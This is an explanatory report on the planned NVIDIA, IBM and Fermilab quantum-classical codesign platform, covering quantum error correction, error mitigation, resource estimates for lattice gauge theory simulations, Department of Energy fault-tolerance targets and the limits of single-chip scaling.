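# The NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab quantum-classical codesign platform

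## What was announced, and the basics of quantum error correction

NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab plan to build a quantum-classical codesign platform, a research system that will put NVIDIA's GPU servers next to IBM's quantum computers. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips that do many simple calculations at once. The platform is meant to help researchers work out how to build larger quantum computers, especially modular ones, which link several quantum processors. The partners announced it on 16 November 2026 at SC26, a supercomputing conference in Chicago. Fermilab, short for Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, is the US Department of Energy's particle physics laboratory in Illinois.

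"Codesign" here means choosing the application, the algorithm, the error-correcting code and the hardware together, because changing one changes the requirements for the others. This is necessary because noise makes a quantum computer's basic operations fail far too often for long calculations. The known remedy, quantum error correction, requires many extra qubits (the units of quantum information) and much ordinary computing. The amount of each depends on the rest of the design.

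Three other pieces of work came out on the same day. NVIDIA released TCBP-JOBS, a faster algorithm for decoding, which is the classical half of error correction. NVIDIA introduced it with the word "Separately" in the subtitle of its release. IBM and NVIDIA, with the quantum computing company Pasqal, helped add quantum processors to Slurm, the program that allocates computing time on many supercomputers. IBM, NVIDIA and the Japanese research institute RIKEN reported a simulation of an iron-sulfur molecule. None of this work came out of the platform, so a good result for the decoder or the simulation is not evidence about the platform.

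### What each partner brings

IBM supplies the quantum computers. In its release, IBM (2026) described the Nighthawk processor as its most powerful yet and rated it at up to 7,500 two-qubit operations on 120 qubits and up to 100,000 samples per second. Those figures are for the second revision, Nighthawk r2, which IBM introduced in September. On 11 November 2026, IBM announced that a third revision, Nighthawk r3, will run 10,000 operations across 520 qubits, and that it plans to link two r3 processors in 2027 into a system with more than 1,000 qubits. IBM did not say whether r3 will join the platform.

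NVIDIA contributes its quantum computing software and the DGX B200, a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. IBM did not say how many servers are involved.

Fermilab contributes through its Superconducting Quantum Materials and Systems Center (SQMS), which IBM joined in 2024. IT-Online's *IBM, Fermilab partner on quantum initiatives* (2024) reported that the center had more than 30 institutions and 500 experts, and described plans that pointed towards the present project. Superconducting qubits work only at temperatures close to absolute zero, and Fermilab has decades of experience cooling large superconducting machines for its accelerators. SQMS was then building a very large refrigerator, Colossus, and designing connections to carry quantum states between devices. Fermilab also has physicists with problems to work on, and IBM listed lattice gauge theories (calculations of how particles such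 as quarks interact, done on a grid that stands in for continuous space), neutrino interactions and nuclear simulations.

Fermilab had also worked with NVIDIA. Researchers from Fermilab and other US national laboratories guided the design of NVQLink, the fast connection between GPUs and quantum processors that NVIDIA (2025) introduced a year earlier. IBM did not mention NVQLink in connection with the platform.

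It is a little unclear who is in charge of the platform. IBM wrote near the top of its release that "IBM and NVIDIA, together with Fermilab" plan to launch it, but called it "Fermilab-led" in the closing paragraph. Anna Grassellino, who directs SQMS, described the platform as a step towards a future Department of Energy quantum computing user facility, where outside scientists can apply for time on the machines.

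### Planned or under way

The announcements mostly describe plans. IBM "plans to collaborate", and the partners "intend to launch" the platform. NVIDIA likewise announced "plans for new collaborations" and wrote that its DGX B200 systems "will connect with" IBM's quantum computers. The news agency dpa-AFX (2026) used the strongest wording in its summary of NVIDIA's release, writing that the two companies "are colocating" the systems. That could mean that technicians have begun to install servers, but it could equally mean that the project is under way in some looser sense. Given IBM's text of the same day, the phrase is weak evidence of anything beyond a plan.

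IBM worded its announcement of a similar platform differently when a machine was already in place. On 5 November 2026, eleven days before the Fermilab announcement, IBM said it "has launched" a platform with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the chipmaker AMD. It named both the laboratory and the supercomputer, Umbra, that stands beside the quantum hardware. IBM disclosed no site, cost, start date or access rules for the Fermilab platform.

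The companies also stressed different purposes. NVIDIA put error-correction research first. IBM's release never uses the phrase "error correction" and focuses on modular machines, scientific applications and "fault-tolerant" computers (ones that keep computing correctly even when parts fail). These aims are compatible, since fault tolerance depends on error correction. But *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a goal that neither company stated, which is to correct errors in real time as the chips run. IBM promised a place to explore and test designs, but did not commit the platform to the harder task of correcting errors during a computation.

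In its release, IBM called the platform "SI-enabled", and Grassellino praised NVIDIA's advances in "accelerated computing and SI". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for artificial intelligence. President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to use it in place of "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the same meaning that artificial intelligence already has in US law: roughly, machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a system that outdoes people, but the order's definition doesn't require that. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "SI" and "AI" in the Department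 of Energy's own announcements, and IBM's release ends by describing the company as a provider of "hybrid cloud and AI".

IBM did not specify what the AI would do on the platform. It might do the decoding, since NVIDIA had earlier announced a decoder built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. But that is a guess, and the mention of AI may refer to little more than the presence of NVIDIA's GPUs.

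### Qubits, gates and shots

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit's state is a combination of the two, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the state that was measured, so the amplitudes are lost. In IBM's machines, each qubit is a small superconducting circuit on a chip called the quantum processing unit (QPU).

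A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes. For Nighthawk's 120 qubits, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁶, far more than any classical memory could hold. But measuring all 120 qubits yields just 120 ordinary bits, so a researcher has to run the same circuit many times and look at the statistics to learn about the amplitudes. Each run, with its measurement results, is called a shot, which is what IBM means by a "sample".

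A circuit is a sequence of gates, which are brief controlled operations on the qubits. A one-qubit gate changes a single qubit. A two-qubit gate makes what happens to one qubit depend on the state of another. The controlled-NOT gate, for example, flips the second qubit if the first is 1. If the first qubit is in an equal combination of 0 and 1 and the second is in 0, the gate turns the pair into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Measuring either qubit alone now gives a random result, but the two results always agree. Physicists call this entanglement, and without it a quantum computer would have no advantage over a classical one. Two-qubit gates usually fail more often than other gates, so hardware makers count them.

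On Nighthawk, a two-qubit gate acts on neighbouring qubits in a square grid. IBM lists 218 couplers, the elements that connect one qubit to the next, for the r2 chip, which matches the number of neighbouring pairs in a 10-by-12 grid. Qubits further apart can interact only through the ones between them, which requires extra gates.

The figure of 100,000 shots per second comes from a change in how Nighthawk r2 resets its qubits, which must all return to 0 before each shot. Left alone, a qubit on this chip holds its energy for about 200 microseconds, according to ITPro's *‘This new system will help you do more quantum computing, faster’*, and earlier processors needed delays of hundreds of microseconds between runs. Nighthawk r2 can connect each qubit to a cold environment that drains its energy on demand. This takes about 25 nanoseconds and cuts the idle time between runs to as little as one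 microsecond. IBM says the new rate is up to 25 times that of its previous processor, Heron, which would put Heron at about 4,000 shots per second.

### How errors add up

The 200 microseconds also indicate how noisy the qubit is, because a qubit that loses its energy during a computation loses its information. A qubit left idle for 20 microseconds has about a 10% chance of this, or 1 − e^(−0.1). Gates add further errors. Stray interactions with neighbours and slightly wrong pulses can flip a qubit from 0 to 1 (a bit flip) or reverse the relative sign of its two amplitudes (a phase flip). Rojas puts typical gate error rates today at one error in every few hundred to few thousand operations.

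That may sound tolerable, but long circuits multiply it. Take an illustrative error of 0.1% per two-qubit gate and a circuit of 7,500 such gates, the top of Nighthawk's rating. If errors strike independently, the chance that none occurs is

0.999^7500 ≈ 0.00055,

or 0.055%. The average run contains seven or eight errors, and about one run in 1,800 contains none. At 100,000 shots per second this leaves some 55 clean shots each second, with nothing to mark them out from the other 99,945.

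The frequency of clean shots is very sensitive to the error rate. At 0.2% per gate, a clean shot would occur about once every 33 seconds, while at 0.01%, nearly half of all shots would be clean.

Even the figure of 55 is somewhat generous, because the calculation leaves out errors in measurement and in idle qubits. It also assumes that the chip can reach IBM's maximum gate count and maximum shot rate together. A chip with 120 qubits can do at most 60 two-qubit gates at once, so 7,500 gates need at least 125 successive layers. At 100,000 shots per second, each shot has 10 microseconds, which leaves under 80 nanoseconds per layer after measurement and reset. A circuit that large may well run at fewer than 100,000 shots per second.

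IBM's claim in the r2 announcement that Nighthawk is accurate on circuits of more than 7,500 gates concerns "accurate observable estimation". An observable is a measurable quantity, such as the energy of a molecule or the magnetization of a material, and estimating it means averaging over many shots. An error in the circuit does not always affect that quantity. Even when most of the shots are faulty, the average can still be accurate if someone can work out how the noise has shifted it and correct for it.

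### Error mitigation

Techniques that do this are called error mitigation. One of the simplest is to increase the noise on purpose and use the change in the result to estimate the value without noise. Suppose researchers measure a quantity as 0.60 at the machine's normal noise level, and as 0.36 when they stretch the circuit to double the noise. If each added dose of noise shrinks the signal by the same factor, that factor is 0.6, and the value without noise must be 1.00. This calculation corrects the result after the measurements are made, but it doesn't make the qubits any more reliable.

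Error mitigation requires more shots. If noise shrinks a signal to a fraction f of its true size, the analyst has to divide by f to restore it, which also magnifies the statistical scatter. Keeping the same precision then takes about 1/f² times as many shots. In the worst case, where any error wipes out the signal, the 7,500-gate circuit has f = 0.00055 and needs about 3.3 million times as many. Doubling the circuit's length multiplies the number of shots by another 3.3 million. Many useful quantities depend on only part of a circuit and so suffer much less, which is why mitigation works as well as it does at present. But the number of shots still grows exponentially, so faster sampling only delays the point at which mitigation becomes impractical. Mitigation also helps little when the user needs one correct answer from a single run, because it improves an average.

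### Error correction

Error correction deals with errors while they are still few. It stores information in many physical qubits, the actual devices on the chip, which together encode a smaller number of protected logical qubits.

The classical version is easy: write each bit three times and take a majority vote. Two features of quantum mechanics stand in the way of simply copying this. An unknown quantum state cannot have copies, and looking at the qubits to take the vote would destroy the amplitudes. The way round both is to encode α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩, which spreads one state over three qubits without copying it, and then to ask only whether neighbouring qubits agree. In |000⟩ and in |111⟩ all neighbours agree, so the answers contain no information about α or β and leave them intact. They do show where a bit flip has struck:

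| What happened | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | agree | agree |
| Qubit 1 flipped | differ | agree |
| Qubit 2 flipped | differ | differ |
| Qubit 3 flipped | agree | differ |

The pair of answers is called the syndrome. A decoder is a classical algorithm that infers from the syndrome which errors probably occurred. For this code, it only has to look up the syndrome in the table.

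The decoder can be wrong. Suppose qubits 1 and 2 both flip. They still agree with each other, but qubit 2 now differs from qubit 3, so the syndrome is the one in the last row. The decoder infers that qubit 3 flipped, because one flip is more likely than two. Flipping qubit 3 as a correction means all three qubits have changed, and the logical qubit now holds α|111⟩ + β|000⟩. This is a logical error, and no later check will reveal it. If each qubit flips with probability p, a logical error occurs with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.1%, that is about 3 in a million, compared with 1 in 1,000 for an unencoded qubit.

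The distance of a code, written d, is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can turn one logical state into another without setting off a check. The three-qubit code has distance 3 against bit flips. A code of distance d can correct any combination of errors on up to (d − 1)/2 qubits, rounded down. The three-qubit code has no protection against phase flips, and practical codes add a second kind of check to catch them.

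On real hardware, the checks are noisy too. Each one requires applying two-qubit gates between the data qubits and an extra check qubit and then measuring the check qubit, and any of these steps can go wrong. The machine therefore repeats the checks over many rounds, producing a long syndrome record in which a single unexpected result may mean a data error or a bad measurement. A lookup table is no longer enough to decode this record, so decoding requires heavy computation. NVIDIA counts decoding among the main bottlenecks of error correction.

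The extra qubits and gates help only if the physical error rate is below a threshold that depends on the code and the decoder; otherwise they introduce more errors than the code removes. Below the threshold, the logical error rate falls roughly as (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and d is the code distance. For the surface code, a much-studied code laid out on a square grid, the threshold is around 1%. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, increasing the distance by two therefore cuts the logical error rate about tenfold. At a logical error rate of one in ten million per operation, a circuit of 7,500 operations would run without error 99.9% of the time.

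The Department of Energy has set a target of 100 logical qubits running 100,000 "hard" operations by late 2028. In its announcement with Oak Ridge, IBM said its experiments so far had reached up to 70 logical qubits and 438 such operations. The target for operations is about 230 times what IBM reported, a much larger gap than the one for qubits. The number of logical qubits is a poor guide by itself because it only measures how much information a code holds. The code's distance measures how well that information is protected.

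Error correction requires many physical qubits. A surface-code qubit of distance 5, which survives any two errors, fills a 9-by-9 patch of the grid, so Nighthawk has room for one. IBM's gross code uses far fewer physical qubits per logical qubit, storing 12 logical qubits at distance 12 in 144 data qubits. But with its check qubits it needs 288 in total, more than twice what Nighthawk r2 has, and it requires connections between distant qubits that a square grid lacks. Researchers who want to study a code of that size today have to simulate it on classical machines or find a way to spread it over several processors.

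## Codesign: from a physics problem to hardware requirements

Codesign starts from a calculation that scientists want to do and works towards a machine that could do it. Researchers pick a physical quantity and an accuracy, choose an algorithm, and count the logical qubits and operations it needs. They use an error-correcting code to convert those counts into physical qubits and running time, then compare the result with hardware that someone could plausibly build. The first estimate is usually far beyond what such hardware could handle, so they change the choice that adds the most qubits or running time and estimate again. In full codesign, they can change the hardware too.

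IBM plans to co-locate NVIDIA's GPUs with its quantum computers, which means putting them in the same place. This shortens the delay between them and allows experiments that need quick answers. Co-location doesn't require codesign, because a laboratory could put the machines side by side without changing the design of either. Physicists can also do a good deal of codesign without a quantum computer.

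Benchmarking tests a machine that already exists. In September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) added QUOPS, a benchmark from Sandia National Laboratories, to its quantum software. QUOPS measures how close a quantum processor is to running practical fault-tolerant applications. A designer can learn from a poor score that the machine falls short, but not which design choice caused the shortfall. To find that out, researchers have to run the same program while changing one choice at a time. In *CUDA-Q Logical*, McCaskey, Lietz and colleagues (2026) describe NVIDIA software for such comparisons and compile one unchanged program by four error-correction routes. Fermilab researchers used this software to compare error-correction codes and hardware in three weeks, which Grassellino said would typically have taken about five months.

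### Why the target problems are hard for classical computers

The platform's target problems (lattice gauge theories, neutrino interactions and nuclear simulations) all involve the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons and holds nuclei together. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of that force, is a gauge theory, which means its particles interact through fields that can be described in more than one way without changing the physics.

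Lattice QCD is one of the big successes of supercomputing. It gives the masses of particles and much about their structure. But according to Davoudi (2026), in *Quantum Simulation of Gauge Theories for Particle and Nuclear Physics*, it does badly on large nuclei, very dense matter such as the inside of a neutron star, and almost anything that changes with time. This last weakness affects neutrino experiments. Their detectors record the particles that emerge after a neutrino hits a nucleus, and physicists need to know how the nucleus responds in order to work out the neutrino's energy.

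The successes depend on treating time as imaginary. In quantum mechanics, each possible history of the fields contributes a complex number e^(iS), where S is a quantity called the action. Replacing t with −iτ changes the contribution to e^(−S_E), where S_E is the imaginary-time form of the action. For ordinary, dilute matter this is a positive number, so a computer can treat it as a probability, sample likely field configurations and average over them.

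This sampling doesn't work in real time because every weight e^(iS) has magnitude 1. No history is more likely than any other, and the answer is the small remainder after nearly everything cancels. Physicists call this the sign problem. It also occurs in imaginary time for dense matter, where an excess of quarks over antiquarks makes the weights complex. Physicists can sample with the absolute values of the weights and average the signs afterwards, but the average sign shrinks exponentially as the lattice grows.

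Suppose the average sign is 0.1 on a small lattice. The number of samples needed to tell the average from zero grows as one over its square, so it takes about 100 samples. On a lattice ten times as large, the average sign is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, and the same task takes 10²⁰ samples. Error mitigation becomes impractical for the same reason, since in both cases a signal shrinks exponentially while the statistical scatter stays the same.

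Tensor networks, another family of classical methods, avoid sampling. They store a quantum state as a chain or grid of small matrices, which takes little memory when different parts of the system are only weakly entangled. But a state with S bits of entanglement between its two halves needs matrices at least 2^S wide, which is about 1,000 for 10 bits and a trillion for 40. Entanglement typically grows steadily with time after a collision or a sudden change.

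A quantum computer has neither difficulty, because its qubits carry the amplitudes and the entanglement themselves. Davoudi cautions, however, that while quantum algorithms have a clear advantage over known classical methods in evolving a state through time, they have no proven advantage in preparing an arbitrary starting state. A simulated collision cannot be more accurate than the preparation of its two incoming particles.

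For some nuclear problems, physicists can treat protons and neutrons, rather than quarks, as the basic particles and use an approximate theory of the forces between them. Davoudi expects this to take less computation, and the resulting problems resemble those in chemistry that quantum computing researchers have studied for longer.

### Writing a gauge theory on qubits

A quantum computer needs the theory in the form of a Hamiltonian, the operator for total energy, which also determines how a state changes with time. On a lattice, matter sits on the sites and the gauge field sits on the links between them. The Hamiltonian has four parts:

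H = H_I + H_M + H_E + H_B.

H_I describes particles hopping between neighbouring sites, which changes the field on the link between them. H_M is the energy of the particles' masses, and H_E is the energy of the electric field on each link. H_B is the magnetic energy, which involves the four links around each small square of the lattice, called a plaquette.

The field on a link can take infinitely many values, but a finite set of qubits can represent only some of them, so physicists have to cut off the range and estimate the error this causes. Most settings of the qubits are also redundant because they violate Gauss's law, which requires the electric field flowing out of a site to match the charge there. Physicists can either keep the redundant states and make sure the circuit never enters them, or solve Gauss's law beforehand, which uses fewer qubits but makes the Hamiltonian more complicated.

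The Schwinger model, which is electromagnetism in one dimension of space, shows the trade well. A line has no plaquettes, so H_B disappears. Gauss's law then fixes the field on every link: it is the sum of all the charges to the left. That removes the gauge field completely and leaves one qubit per site, which records whether the site holds a particle. But the electric energy is now

H_E = (g²/2) Σₙ (Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ)²,

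where g is the strength of the interaction and Qₖ is the charge at site k. Multiplying out the squares gives a term for practically every pair of sites, however far apart. On 112 sites that is about 6,000 pairs. At two two-qubit gates per pair, a single time step takes some 12,000 gates, before any extra ones to bring distant qubits together.

The exact evolution for a time t, e^(−iHt), is too complicated to apply at once, so the circuit applies each part of H in turn for a short time t/n and repeats the sequence n times. This method, called Trotterization, is more accurate with a larger n but requires proportionally more gates.

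### Gauge theories on IBM's processors

One of the largest such experiments on IBM hardware used this model. In *Quantum Simulations of Hadron Dynamics in the Schwinger Model using 112 Qubits* (2024), Roland Farrell and colleagues prepared the vacuum, placed a hadron (a composite particle, like a proton) at its center, let the state evolve, and measured how the hadron spread.

The team avoided handling all 6,000 pairs by dropping the long-distance terms. They lost very little by doing so because, in the Schwinger model, opposite charges gather around any charge and screen it, so correlations between distant particles decay exponentially. The team also used classical computers to find good preparation circuits on small lattices, then extended the pattern to the large one. Farrell's thesis, *High Energy Physics from Low Energy Physics* (2024), describes an earlier use of this method to prepare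 the vacuum on 100 qubits.

The longest run covered 14 time steps with 13,858 two-qubit gates, little more than a single step would have needed with every pair included. That is nearly twice the number of gates IBM rates Nighthawk for, and the run used an older chip. Error mitigation made this possible, and it helped that what happens at one site depends mainly on nearby gates. The results agreed well with a tensor-network simulation, which is good evidence that the hardware and the mitigation worked but also means that a classical computer could still do this calculation.

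Simulations of richer theories have so far used much smaller lattices. *A Framework for Quantum Simulations of Energy-Loss and Hadronization* (2025) simulates a heavy quark moving through a one-dimensional SU(2) gauge theory, a simpler relative of the strong force. The simulation needed 18 qubits of an IBM Heron processor for three sites, and its output was again checked against classical results. In two dimensions, Davoudi's examples include an IBM run of two time steps on a single plaquette. *Nonperturbative string dynamics in a (2+1)D lattice gauge theory* (2026), from IBM's Zurich laboratory, describes the most recent experiment, which is also two-dimensional. It concerns the strings of field that tie charges together and ran on the ibm_phoenix processor.

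### A worked estimate

The requirements are on a different scale for a problem that physicists want to solve. In *Primitive Quantum Gates for an SU(3) Discrete Subgroup*, Gustafson, Lamm and colleagues (2026) estimated the quantum computing resources needed to calculate a shear viscosity, which measures how strongly a fluid's layers resist sliding past one another. Three of the four authors work at Fermilab. The theory they used has the strong force's gauge group, SU(3), but no quarks.

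SU(3) has infinitely many elements, so it is replaced with a subgroup of 648 elements. Specifying one element takes four three-way choices and three two-way choices, since 3⁴ × 2³ = 648. Each three-way choice needs two qubits and each two-way choice needs one, for a total of 11 qubits per link. The lattice has 10 × 10 × 10 sites. If it wraps around at the edges, it has three links per site, or 3,000 in all. The field then needs 33,000 logical qubits, not counting working space.

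T gates account for most of the resources that gates require. Most error-correcting codes can perform only a limited set of gates with few resources, and that set is not enough for general computation. Adding the T gate makes it sufficient, but each T gate uses up a specially prepared state, which the machine has to produce in a separate area called a factory. Rotating a qubit by an arbitrary angle to a precision of ε takes on average 1.15 log₂(1/ε) + 9.2 T gates, or about 47 at ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

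Gustafson and colleagues estimate that 50 time steps require 23 to 68 billion T gates. The lower figure averages about 150,000 T gates per link per step. They allow a total error of 10⁻⁸ from approximating the rotations, and hardware faults need a separate error budget.

*Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling* (2026) contains a standard recipe for that budget. In a surface code of distance d, each logical qubit fails in each round of checks with probability of about

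p_L = 0.1 × (100p)^((d+1)/2),

which is the surface code's scaling law with its threshold of 1% filled in. Multiply this by the number of logical qubits and the number of rounds, and require the total to stay below 1%. If the machine performs one T gate at a time and each takes d rounds, then 33,000 qubits and 23 billion gates require p_L to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at a physical error rate of 0.1%. That means a distance of 35.

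A compact "rotated" surface code at distance d uses 2d² physical qubits per logical qubit. The alternative in the table is IBM's two-gross code, a larger relative of the gross code. The two-gross code stores 12 logical qubits at distance 18 in 576 physical qubits, including check qubits.

| | Surface code, p = 0.1% | Surface code, p = 0.01% | Two-gross code, p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 35 | 17 | 18 |
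| Physical qubits per logical qubit | 2,450 | 578 | 48 |
| Physical qubits for the lattice | 81 million | 19 million | 1.6 million |

These figures are rough because they leave out the factories and the extra qubits for logical operations, and because codes with similar distances do not fail at exactly the same rate. Still, the twelvefold saving is in line with *Tour de gross* (2025), which found that an architecture built on such codes supports about ten times as many logical qubits as a surface-code one for the same number of T gates.

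The table has no two-gross column for an error rate of 0.1% because the code's distance of 18 would be far too small at that rate. Engineers can enlarge a surface-code patch by two rows and columns whenever they need more protection, but codes of the gross family come only in particular sizes, and only five were available for *Assessing Finite Scalability in Early Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing for Homogeneous Catalysts* (2025). The family also needs long-range connections between qubits, so it requires a different hardware design as well as lower error rates.

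Running time is also a constraint. At one microsecond per round, a T gate at distance 35 takes 35 microseconds, so 23 billion of them in sequence take nine days. That is the time for one shot, and calculating a viscosity requires averaging over many shots. If the machine could perform 1,000 T gates at once, a shot would take about 11 minutes. The shorter run would also need less error protection, so the distance could fall to 29 and the lattice would need 56 million qubits. But the factories would have to deliver 1,000 prepared states every 29 microseconds.

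A lattice suits this kind of parallel work because links far apart do not affect each other within a step, and the surface code suits it because every logical qubit has its own patch. Codes that pack many logical qubits into one block generally allow fewer simultaneous operations on them, so the code that needs the fewest qubits might give the slowest answer. Which code is better depends on the calculation, and codesign is a way to work that out.

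### The 2028 target and the Oak Ridge platform

The Department of Energy's first goal is far more modest. In May 2026 it asked companies whether they could deliver a machine by 2028 with 150 to 250 logical qubits that could run 100,000 "hard" gates, such as T gates, with a logical error rate of 10⁻⁸ per operation. According to Quantum Computing Report's *U.S. Department of Energy Issues RFI for 2028 Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computer*, the department expected broad scientific impact to require more than 1,000 logical qubits and about a billion hard gates, by the early to mid-2030s.

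A month later, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026) made the goal part of a programme called Quantum Genesis, which includes a competition for companies. The competition's rules, published in September, set the minimum at 100 logical qubits. FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* reported a main pool of $100 million for teams that reach that minimum, plus up to $50 million each for reaching 150 and 200. The department is paying separately for a laboratory to benchmark the machines. Only $2.5 million of the prize money comes from the 2026 budget, and the rest depends on Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Launches $215M Quantum Genesis Q Competition* (2026).

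Both outlets described the goal as "hundreds of millions" of fault-tolerant operations, which seems to conflict with 100,000. The larger number probably counts all logical operations, and the smaller counts only the hard ones.

At 11 qubits per link, 100 logical qubits can hold nine links, enough for two neighbouring plaquettes. The number of gates is the tighter limit. At the average gate count in the viscosity estimate, 100,000 T gates would not take even one link through one time step. Useful experiments are still possible, because a small calculation could accept lower precision and simpler gauge groups need far fewer resources. But the viscosity calculation would exceed even the department's goal for the 2030s, by a factor of 33 in qubits and at least 23 in gates. High-energy physics is unlikely to be the first field to benefit. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, as summarized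 by Quantum Computing Report, found materials science closest to an advantage.

IBM wants to use the platform it launched with AMD and Oak Ridge's Quantum Science Center to close the gap between its own 438 hard operations and the 2028 target. IBM (2026) did not state the logical error rate of its experiments in its announcement, so it is hard to judge how far they are from the 10⁻⁸ the department had in mind.

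The platform pairs Nighthawk with Umbra, which belongs to Oak Ridge. According to FedScoop's *Oak Ridge teams up with IBM, AMD*, Umbra is in IBM's computing center in Poughkeepsie, New York, and is connected to Oak Ridge's main supercomputing facility. Researchers will run different error-correction methods and compare the qubits, time, samples and classical computing each one needs. They can measure qubits during a calculation and act on the result, set the exact timing of control signals, and read the raw measurement data.

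Codesign includes deciding which classical chip should handle each task. IT-Online's *AMD builds the classical foundation for quantum’s future* (2026) described AMD's proposal, in which ordinary processors would coordinate the work and GPUs would run simulations and other highly parallel calculations. Chips with reprogrammable circuits would sit near the quantum processor and handle control and decoding, whose results are useless if they arrive late.

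This work codesigns error correction with classical hardware, and the physics problem plays little part in it. The Fermilab platform has a wider scope, from applications to links between processors, but less of it is in place. Even the Oak Ridge project is limited, because the gross code will not fit on Nighthawk. Scott Crowder, an IBM vice president, told FedScoop that the platform "doesn't solve everything" and called it a first step.

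### How strong is the case for codesign?

Codesign is worthwhile only if the design choices affect each other. McCaskey and colleagues say that decisions at each level can change an estimate by orders of magnitude, and the figures above support this. But the largest reductions in estimated resources in this field came from better algorithms alone. For full QCD in a box 10 femtometres wide (a few times the width of a small nucleus), Davoudi gives an estimate of 10⁴⁹ to 10⁵⁰ T gates with one method and about 10²⁷ with a newer one, on roughly the same 10¹¹ qubits. That reduction of about 22 orders of magnitude required no hardware redesign, so it supports funding algorithm research but only weakly supports codesign.

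Better support comes from cases where knowledge of one level changed another. Farrell's team used the screening of charges to fit a theory with long-range interactions onto a chip with short-range connections. *Qudit stabiliser codes for Z_N lattice gauge theories with matter* (2026) builds on codes that use Gauss's law as an error check. A state that violates the law must contain an error, so redundancy that looked wasteful provides part of the error correction.

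Intuition about which hardware suits a problem is not always reliable, however, so it has to be checked with a full gate count. Gustafson and colleagues also considered running their calculation on a machine that mixes qubits with qutrits, which have three levels. The mathematical group they used involves three-way choices that match qutrits exactly, which suggested a saving. Yet they estimated that the calculation would need between 1.3 and 5.9 trillion R gates, the resource-intensive gates of that design, which is more than 50 times the number of T gates needed on qubits. This is not a ratio of running times, because the two kinds of gate may not require the same resources.

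The case for codesign is weakest, for now, on the physics side. Hardware designers need requirements, and high-energy physicists can't yet supply firm ones. Davoudi calls a complete resource estimate for QCD an open problem, largely because nobody can reliably estimate the resources needed to prepare the starting states. Estimates covering the whole calculation are among the goals of a research programme at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, *High-Energy Physics into an Era of Fault-Tolerant and Error-Corrected Quantum Computing*. The government is not much further along. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*, notes that the Department of Energy has named eight science problems for judging the first fault-tolerant machines but has not published benchmarks for them.

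Codesign also requires someone to act on the results. *SCAC Quantum Subcommittee Report* (Grassellino, July 2026) presents the findings of a panel that advises the department. Scientists and companies had told the panel that codesign requires quantum computers to be more than "black boxes", and that researchers need access to control systems and diagnostics. IBM is offering much of this access on the Oak Ridge platform but has not said what Fermilab's users will get. The Fermilab platform will start with a finished chip. IBM's Jerry Chow said the partners plan to explore how real problems can help shape future architectures, but IBM has made no public commitment to change its designs on Fermilab's advice.

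Another worry is that designs tuned to one application, or to one company's chips, may not carry over to others, and some certainly won't. A circuit laid out for Nighthawk's square grid makes little sense on trapped ions, where any qubit can interact with any other, and Farrell's shortcut works only for theories in which charges screen each other. Davoudi expects hardware details to stop mattering to algorithm designers once machines are fault-tolerant, which would make many current tricks obsolete. Grassellino's panel found broad agreement that it is too early to settle on one technology. The platform is in slight tension with that finding because it is built from one company's quantum chips and another's GPUs.

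I think the objection has less force against decoders, compilers and methods of estimating resources, because researchers can rerun these for another machine.

Specialized designs have also found wider use before. In the early 2000s, physicists at Columbia University and engineers at IBM built a supercomputer called QCDOC purely for lattice QCD. Scientists in many other fields later used IBM's Blue Gene machines, which had much in common with QCDOC.

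Portability will matter for the user facility that Fermilab hopes to see. The department's June announcement included a National Quantum Supercomputing User Facility with several types of quantum computer, but named no site. Grassellino's panel advised the department not to base the decision to build on a number of logical qubits alone, but to consider whether the machines can support compelling research and run reliably. The panel left open whether to start early with a small system or wait for a larger one. It also suggested that several laboratories might eventually host different technologies. Fermilab would be a natural candidate to host one because of its experience with superconducting machines. Users who move between sites would need software that runs at all of them.

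## Modular quantum computers and the links between processors

Nighthawk r2 is too small for the gross code, and IBM's first response is a bigger chip, the 520-qubit Nighthawk r3. But the viscosity calculation would need at least 1.6 million physical qubits, far more than any superconducting chip could hold. A modular computer spreads the qubits over many chips. The links between the chips have to carry quantum states, and so far they are noisier than the gates within a chip.

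### Why one chip cannot keep growing

A superconducting chip has many more parts than usable qubits. IBM's Nighthawk r2 has 458 physical qubits, of which 120 are programmable, and r3 has 2,034, of which 520 are programmable, according to Hardwareluxx's *IBM Quantum Nighthawk r3*. Dotson (2026) says in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations* that the rest are supporting parts such as couplers and reset elements.

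Nearly all of these parts have to work. If each one has a 99.9% chance of working, independently of the others, 63% of r2-sized chips would be perfect, but only 13% of r3-sized ones. A chip ten times larger than r3 would have about a one in 700 million chance of being perfect. A manufacturer who needs ten perfect r3-sized chips can make about 77, test them and throw away the bad ones. Real machines can tolerate a few defects, so these estimates are too pessimistic, but larger chips are still less likely to be usable.

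Wiring and cooling are also limits. Many parts need their own control line from room-temperature electronics. Each line takes up space and conducts heat into the refrigerator, whose coldest stage can typically remove only tens of microwatts.

Crosstalk occurs when a pulse meant for one qubit disturbs another. Designers reduce it by tuning neighbouring qubits to different frequencies, but the usable range is narrow, so a large chip has to reuse frequencies. A larger chip also resonates at lower frequencies, which may coincide with those of the qubits.

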